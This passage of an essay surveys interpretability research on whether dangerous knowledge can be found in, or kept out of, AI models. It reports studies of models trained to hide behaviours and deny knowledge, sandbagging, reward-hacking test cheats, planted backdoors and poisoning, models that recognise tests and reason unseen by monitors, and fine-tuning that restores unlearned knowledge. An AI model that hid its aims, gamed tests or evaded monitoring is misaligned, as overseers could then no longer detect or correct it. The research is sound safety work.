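Bushnaq and colleagues removed the remainder and ran the model with different selections of parts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random settings | 2.84 | 26.9% |
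| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. With all the parts on, the model predicts as well as the original did after 82.4 per cent of its training computation. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so the final improvement of 0.01 took almost a fifth of the computation. The bottom row looks worse by this measure than by loss. A rise of 0.31 in loss means that the model gives the right token about 27 per cent less probability on average, but the original had already reached that level 8 per cent of the way through training.

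The 82 per cent shows only that the remainder is small, because every part is on in that row. The claim that a model needs about 205 parts at a time is based on the row with 11.8 per cent. That is similar to the tenth that OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 recovered, but the dictionary replaced only one layer, while this decomposition covers all the layers of a much smaller model. The comparison is also rough because the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

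The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. The team measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At the higher values, the predictions are essentially unrelated to the original ones, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal.

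Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible search. A search that adjusts thousands of parts can add up tiny amounts of noise in a way that would hardly ever happen in practice. That seems reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They hope to explain single examples, combine the explanations into accounts of whole behaviours, and eventually account for the entire model. This plan works only if the parts that matter for one example don't interfere with another example.

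One of their examples shows how a weak test can mislead. After "< u , v" the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A search that switched off all the unimportant parts together found a circuit of 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly, but the same circuit failed completely under adversarial settings. When the team searched with the adversarial test on a nearly identical prediction, the resulting circuit had 162 parts. The small circuit contained some of the main steps but left out most of the computation.

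### Changing emoticons by hand

If researchers understand what a part does, they should be able to predict what changing it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts of one MLP matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but hardly active on the same characters elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o".

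The hand edit compared less favourably with fine-tuning, in which the team trained small additions to the same matrix to do the same job. With 947 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, it had fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The team says it cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. Still, the hand edit needed no training examples, and its effect followed from the description of the part.

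### A faster method, tried on a larger model

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applied parameter decomposition to only one matrix of the open model Qwen-3-8B. That matrix has about 17 million weights, or 0.2 per cent of the model.

Their method pairs each part with one feature of the model's activations, and the part is on only when that feature is active. Training compares the sum of the active parts with the matrix's output, whereas the April method compares the model's final predictions. In a deep network, those predictions give only a weak indication of what one matrix in the middle is doing, so the direct comparison gives training more information about that matrix.

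Cao and colleagues used an intruder test to check whether the parts made sense. A language model acts as judge. It sees four passages on which a part is active and one taken from a different part, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On the Qwen matrix, the judge was right 57 per cent of the time for the new method and 22 per cent for the April method, which the team had trained on the same matrix. On GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the scores were 68 and 37 per cent. Evidently the April method doesn't work as well on larger models, at least as this team applied it.

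They also removed parts from the Qwen matrix to test whether this would affect only one chosen feature. The edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing the same number of parts at random, while edits with the April method were no more selective than random ones. The selectivity score, which is the change in the chosen feature divided by the change in the others, was still low at 0.053.

The gain in scale came with weaker guarantees. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that the output survive arbitrary ablations, because these mostly made the results worse. The parts therefore describe only what the matrix does on the 2 billion tokens of text used to train them. The description can omit anything in the matrix that isn't used to process this text, and there is no remainder to show that something is missing.

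The same team did split a whole model, GPT-2 small. They divided its 72 matrices into 442,368 parts which, if all are in use, contain twelve times as many numbers as the matrices. In the layer-7 MLP, they found a part that responds to mentions of NBC, ABC and Fox and passes its result to another part associated with news in general. They also looked for a mechanism that other researchers had already mapped. Given a sentence in which one name appears twice and another once, the model continues with the name that appeared once. The team found parts corresponding to the known steps, and removing one pair from the weights suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. Some parts were less specific than expected, such as one for "the word after a name" where the mechanism requires "the word after John".

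### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Researchers use decomposition to try to understand weights that were not trained to be readable. In November 2025, OpenAI instead trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, so researchers can follow them from one neuron to the next. The remaining nonzero weights form small circuits for particular tasks.

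For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models offered a better trade-off. However, the method requires training a new model, so it doesn't make the weights of existing models readable. OpenAI's researchers suggested training a sparse model to match the internal representations of an ordinary one and serve as a readable stand-in. That would have the same problem as transcoders, because the readable weights would belong to a different model.

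Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether each nonzero weight has its own describable function. For each weight in a sample from the MLP layers, their program set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used those places to write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One weight mattered around words about speaking, such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

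The program scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then doing the reverse. Suppose that removing a weight altogether raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the rise to 0.0009, then 10 per cent of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so here it is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text a rule could cover was needed because a rule that always applied would score perfectly for every weight.

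| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state in their abstract that 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description of this kind. On their strictest test, shown in the last column, the figures are 15.0 and 9.6 per cent. These percentages exclude weights that are zero, which need no explanation. Counting them would make more than 99 per cent of the Python model's weights appear explained, even though at least five-sixths of its nonzero weights have no reliable description.

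The difference between sparse and ordinary models is large on every version of the test, and widens as the test gets stricter. In ordinary models, single weights are the wrong unit to describe, which is why researchers split the matrices into parts. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does then or how it works with other weights.

### Can a language model read weights as text?

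On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT proposed in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that researchers might skip these methods and give the weights directly to a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network that played a video game. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network, but it identified the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. They also asked Astra to improve a small Qwen model's performance in mathematics. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, and its score on a standard test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

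Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute began checking these results the next day. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game for every network (12 out of 12), but did no better than chance after the team shuffled the weights. So the models do get information from the numbers. Most of it comes from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board, and a person can see the same things in a heat map of those weights, such as Breakout's paddle along the bottom row. The Qwen result is also less remarkable than it sounds. Astra could use Python and run the model in that experiment, and a critic cited in the paper says the edit stopped the model from getting stuck in loops rather than making it better at mathematics.

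The team then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly identified nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game, but it reported that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually had to use a separate action. In another game, a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, and Astra never identified where the bullets came from. It generally recovered the layout of the board but missed most of the rules.

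They also gave Astra two language models with 190 million weights each and told it that someone had poisoned one. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. When the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 runs out of 10. When it appeared only in a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 out of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Its evidence in the successful runs was that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models. Astra took those tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

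Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar mixture of accurate observation and guesswork after giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters. One classifier had learned to sort a well-known set of pictures into four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude correctly identified a group of four outputs and a group of six, and named the picture set. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the two groups in their new places but named the classes in the usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a network trained on animal photographs, and labelled its output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once.

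Special training helps, at least with very small networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the output of transformers with about 2,000. At first its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, because it ignored the weight matrices and copied part of the input, which gave the right answer that often. They then split the calculation into five multiplications by the weights and left the steps between them to ordinary code, and accuracy on new networks rose to 99 per cent. But a computer can run a network of that size instantly, so this only establishes that a language model can learn to take in weights accurately.

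In their more useful experiment, the researchers trained the language model to answer questions about anomalies in the weights, such as neurons that never fire. Although it had seen no backdoors in training, its answers identified 94 per cent of the networks with one common type of backdoor and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean ones. It did less well on backdoors that took other routes through the network. Like Astra, it could detect something unusual but did not explain what the network would do.

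Language models have read a network completely in one case. Astra had written the weights of a network that plays Breakout, and Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and Astra had set them to carry out a strategy it could state in words. This network, much like the one that did clock arithmetic, was readable because it contained a short program.

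### The distance to the largest models

The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes, so Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is the best available yardstick.

| Approach | Largest model tried | Share covered | Readability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 67 million weights | Everything except the embeddings, but the parts needed at each token recover only 8 to 12% of training compute | Locating and describing, with one prediction confirmed by an edit |
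| Decomposition tied to activations, whole model | GPT-2 small, 124 million | All 72 matrices | Locating and describing a few mechanisms |
| Decomposition tied to activations, one matrix | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion | About 0.2% of the weights | Locating and describing |
| Rules for single weights | Sparse models with tens of thousands of non-zero weights | 10 to 15% of the non-zero weights sampled | Predicting when a weight matters |
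| General language model reading text | 190 million | All the weights as input, with no measure of how much it understood | Telling a poisoned model from a clean one |
| Specially trained reader | About 2,000 | All the weights | Predicting outputs, with help from code |

Kimi K3 is about 42,000 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and 350 times the size of Qwen-3-8B. If the number of live parts grew in proportion to the weights, which nobody has tested, Kimi K3 would have around a billion. People could not read a billion descriptions, though AI agents might write and sort them. The decomposition would also be hard to train, and the April method's weak results on a single Qwen matrix suggest that more computing power alone won't be enough.

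None of these methods has produced a list of what a model knows. Decomposition comes closest, because its parts and remainder together contain all the weights the researchers split. But a label such as "news organisations" doesn't include what the model knows about NBC. To get that, a researcher would have to work out how the parts combine, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't yet done this even for their small model. Their graphs show which parts influence which others and how strongly, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone.

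## Can inspection show that dangerous knowledge is absent?

If a model writes out a working procedure for growing a dangerous virus, its developer knows that the model has that knowledge, even if many earlier attempts to elicit it failed. A failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is absent, because the next prompt or round of training might succeed. To show absence, the developer has to search everywhere the knowledge could be and have reason to think the search would have found it.

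### Ten items out of a thousand

Suppose a model holds 1,000 hazardous items, such as steps in laboratory procedures, and an inspection has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, it misses 10. If the chance of finding each item is independent of the others, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. An even chance of missing nothing would require a miss rate no higher than about one in 1,400, and a 95 per cent chance would require one no higher than about one in 19,500.

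In practice, misses probably come in clusters. An autoencoder trained on text that never mentions a pathogen is likely to miss everything about that pathogen. The table keeps the 0.99 but assumes that the inspection finds or misses items in groups.

| Items found or missed together | Average number missed | Chance of missing none | Average number missed when any are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00004 | 10 |
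| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 1,000 |

Clustering makes a perfect result much more likely, but it also makes a failure more serious. Ten steps scattered across many procedures might be useless to an attacker, while 100 steps about the same pathogen could be a complete recipe.

A second tool may catch what the first one misses. If each tool finds 99 per cent of 1,000 items and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1 items on average get past both, and the chance of missing none rises to about 90 per cent. But if researchers built both tools from the same text, the second may miss exactly what the first one missed.

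The 0.99 is hard to establish because researchers can measure a tool's success only on items they already know about, and those are probably easier to find. Templeton and colleagues could check their features against a public list of London boroughs, but no comparable list exists of the hazardous things a model has learned.

Even a complete list of the facts stored in a model's weights would not show everything the model can do, because a strong model may be able to work out a missing step from general biology, just as a good chemist can plan a synthesis they have never read about. Inspection would therefore have to reveal which conclusions the model could reach as well as which facts it holds, and nobody has a method for that.

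### Looking for something that someone has planted

Since nobody knows everything a model has learned, researchers test their methods by planting something in a model and asking other people, or AI agents, to find it.

Anthropic did this in 2025 with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to please an automated scoring system. Four teams knew that the model might have a hidden objective but not what it was. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

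*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison closer to the problem of hidden knowledge. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave an AI auditor several techniques, some of which examined the model's internals. The best techniques in all three settings used prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Starting the answer with "The user's gender is" makes a denial harder. None of the interpretability tools did better than prefilling, which does not involve examining the model's internals.

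AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

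An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. They had a second language model write many varied prompts, ran the target model on them, and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone.

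Interpretability tools helped the agent on some models and hindered it on others. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, the agent averaged 46.9 per cent with the five tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with conversation. One of the five, which pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the average; the other four averaged about 51 per cent. The best prompting tool reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. On models with the stronger training, the interpretability tools lowered the agent's performance by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

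Part of the trouble was that the agent used the tools badly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. For this model, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another problem was that the honesty tool often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

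Inspection also had successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 run out of 16, the autoencoder raised that to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Prompting with the help of a second model did about as well as the oracles, at 15.

A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tools and prompts to matter less as agents improve. They also suggest that real cases may be harder than their tests, because they planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

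All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent correctly concludes that a model has none. But its success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent before the audit, the audit never raises false alarms, and it finds nothing.

| If the behaviour is there, the audit finds it | Chance that it is there after a clean audit |
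|---|---|
| 22.2% (average over all tools, hardest group of models) | 8.0% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 4.5% |
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest group) | 1.5% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 0.1% |

For the models that are hardest to audit, a clean result should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a behaviour is hidden. In the best case, a clean audit makes a hidden behaviour much less likely, which is useful, but the remaining risk is still one that few people would accept for a weapon of mass destruction.

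Moreover, these experiments mostly concern habits, which are easier to detect than knowledge. The agent needed only conversation to reliably catch models that always flatter their users. The experiments closest to a search for hidden knowledge are those on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that auditors who could only question such models failed to identify them.

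Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can in some cases plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers have tried to avoid the need for inspection by using "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge after training. A typical method is to train the model further until it answers questions on the unwanted subject wrongly or with nonsense, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The model then fails tests on that subject, but it may still contain the knowledge and just not use it when asked.

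In 2024 Deeb and Roger devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights or only hides it. They took a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning methods to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on the right answers to some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one battle doesn't tell you the year of another, so any improvement on the remaining questions had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts learned in the model's original training, the model recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

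Deeb and Roger tested the model only on facts that they had left out of the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have taught it the answers. Without this precaution, a model that answers questions about virology after being fine-tuned on virology may just have been taught the subject again. Deeb and Roger also found that facts added by a later round of fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from the original training. Experiments with planted knowledge may therefore make both removal and detection look easier than they are.

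In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested an ideal case by training a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen the material. The two models' outputs became very similar, but a little fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. The researchers then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had gone through unlearning. The new network learned the wanted abilities, and the unwanted ones were much harder to restore.

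Two models can give nearly the same answers even though only one has the knowledge in an easily recoverable form. Ordinary questioning cannot reveal this difference, which is in the weights. Such a pair would be a good test for interpretability tools, because researchers would know which model has the easily recoverable knowledge. For now, the most convincing way to expose leftover knowledge is to fine-tune the model and see what knowledge returns.

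Like other tests, though, fine-tuning can show that knowledge is still present but can't prove that it is absent. If the knowledge doesn't return after a day of training, a more determined attacker might recover it by training for a week or finding better examples. Testers can establish how much effort a given kind of attack needs, which is useful to know. The poor record of unlearning is one reason other researchers filter the training data beforehand or try to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable module.

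This history should also make us cautious about any future claim that someone has found a model's knowledge of a subject and deleted it. Removing the parts that interpretability tools identify, and then showing that the model fails a test, would be the same kind of evidence that people once offered for unlearning. The claim would be convincing only if the model still failed the test after fine-tuning on related facts.

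### What can interpretability be expected to do?

Reliably detecting most model problems, Amodei's goal for 2027, would be a considerable achievement, but it would be far from enough to show that dangerous knowledge is absent. A tool that found 900 of the 1,000 hazardous items would meet the goal and still miss 100. The audit results do not suggest that the tools were close to this goal in early 2026, although the agents that use them have improved quickly since then.

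In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little practical insight, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They noted that people who study complex systems such as the weather do not start from single molecules, and they would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and work downwards.

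This is a strong objection to the hope that a person will one day understand a whole model, and the study of athletes that Google DeepMind's team largely gave up on fits it well. It is a weaker objection to automated search, because a developer can check whether a model has stored a procedure for making nerve gas without understanding the whole model. If AI agents could write and check the descriptions, the length of the explanation would matter much less than its accuracy. Working from large-scale patterns may be a good way to detect dishonesty, but there is no obvious way to use it to produce a complete list of what a model knows.

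Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a partly similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and that it measures progress by experiment. Neel Nanda had done such reverse engineering himself, leading the work on clock arithmetic.

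In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this in a Claude Sonnet model by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. This simple technique worked better than more complex ones. Questioning alone can't do what steering did here, but steering doesn't require or produce an inventory of what the model knows.

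Other researchers continue with full reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and names Bushnaq, Sharkey and Olah among them. Their best argument concerning dangerous knowledge is that partial tools can keep finding it, but only a method that accounts for all the weights could support a claim that it is absent.

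Companies that sell interpretability are also optimistic. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire argues that tests from the outside had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. The example shows that outside testing can fail, but it doesn't show that inspection would have succeeded. In AuditBench, a year later, the agent caught flattery, among other behaviours, through conversation.

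I think the defenders are right about what a proof of absence would need, and that the pragmatists are right that such a proof is not close, because Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet fully explained even their small model.

Anthropic's team has also moved some way towards the pragmatists. The reason Lindsey gives, which has little to do with disappointment, is that developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, and this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The more reasoning a model does without writing it out, the more developers need tools that examine its activations. Prompting beat interpretability in AuditBench, but this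 may change if what models write becomes less informative.

Much of the team's recent work has been investigating incidents, including Claude models' attacks on real computer systems. Investigators know what the model did and want to know why, so there is something definite to find. Interpretability is better suited to explaining a known action than to certifying that a model contains nothing dangerous.

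### What assurance about a frontier model rests on

Developers have to make decisions about their strongest models before this dispute is settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as an ability to plan and act against the company without its monitoring detecting it.

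Much of the rest of the argument depends on that claim. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment in these models, but this is much weaker evidence that there is little to find if the models are good at hiding it. Anthropic lists the possibility that they are among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that some kinds of misalignment appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

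METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

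Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) had already raised similar doubts in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

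Anthropic's report assesses misalignment separately from knowledge of how to make a weapon, but both assessments have to draw conclusions from what testers failed to find. METR's main reason for reassurance about misalignment is that a model with limited capabilities may be unable to do much harm even if its aims are bad. That reason does not apply when the question is whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because its capabilities are what is in doubt.

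## Can a model be built so that dangerous knowledge is kept separate?

Developers who can't find dangerous knowledge in a finished model can instead try to control what the model learns during training and which weights store it. This makes part of the problem much easier, because people can read training text but not weights. There is far too much text to check by hand, though, so programs have to sort it. One experiment used 550 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read without a break.

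### Leaving the text out

The simplest approach is data filtering, which means removing unwanted text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They first had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a further check. A small classifier then screened the rest and kept the harmless ones.

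The strong filter removed every document with suspicious terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0 per cent of documents there. On fill-in-the-blank questions about biology related to weapons, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

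O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. But the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack used only about 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the hazardous papers and the test questions together cost over $200,000 to produce.

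Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such a text. A safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the dangerous subject comes up stopped models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

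Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on habits such as toxicity, even though habits are easier to find by inspecting a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest the difference arises because exact scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without any exact knowledge.

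Another drawback is that filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but withhold it from everyone else has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for the largest ones.

### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed restricting this. In simplified form, the update to each weight is

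w' = w − η · m · g

where g is the gradient (how the error changes as the weight increases), η sets the size of the step, and m is a mask. Ordinary training has m = 1 everywhere. With gradient routing, m depends on the text, so virology text can have m = 1 for a few chosen weights and m = 0 for the rest. After training, the developer deletes the chosen weights.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues showed that routing can also give part of a model a known meaning. They trained a model with 303 million weights and, in most layers, let it learn to predict the word "California" only through the first coordinate of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once some weights specialise in a subject, they help to predict related text, so training does less to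 build the same knowledge elsewhere in the network.

Absorption matters because nobody can label all the dangerous text. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. They deleted the neurons, repaired the general damage with a little training, and retrained the model briefly on two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the loss calculation hardly changed the result, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

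In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model retains from text that should have been labelled for removal but wasn't. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two numbers, the leakage, is 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because it leaves unlabelled text in the training data and the model learns from it normally. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

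They also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, which they had trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as with strict filtering, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. Their method made the model learn general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficiently.

### GRAM

The most developed version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described how it adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

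h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the ordinary MLP layer and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core consists of E₁, the attention layers and everything else the subjects share. In the main experiment, the kind of text determined what happened at each training step.

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
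|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module a fifth of the time | Every part that is on |
| Labelled virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core half the time |

Occasionally switching on a random module during training teaches the core, meaning the model's general weights, to work well with or without it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version, in which the core stays frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment, however, the core also learned from half of this text. Letting the core learn from more of it improves the model's command of virology but makes the separation less complete.

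Roland and colleagues measured performance the same way Bushnaq and colleagues did. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts as well as an ordinary model does halfway through training on all the data.

Roland and colleagues first trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. On stories about aliens, the model scored 0.99 with the module and 0.69 without it, almost exactly matching models trained with and without those stories. But on the topic "Eras", it scored 0.93 with the module and about 0.90 without it. A model that had never seen the "Eras" stories also scored 0.90, because it had learned nearly everything it needed from the other stories. If a model can learn a subject from general text, neither filtering the specialist text nor deleting a module will remove that knowledge.

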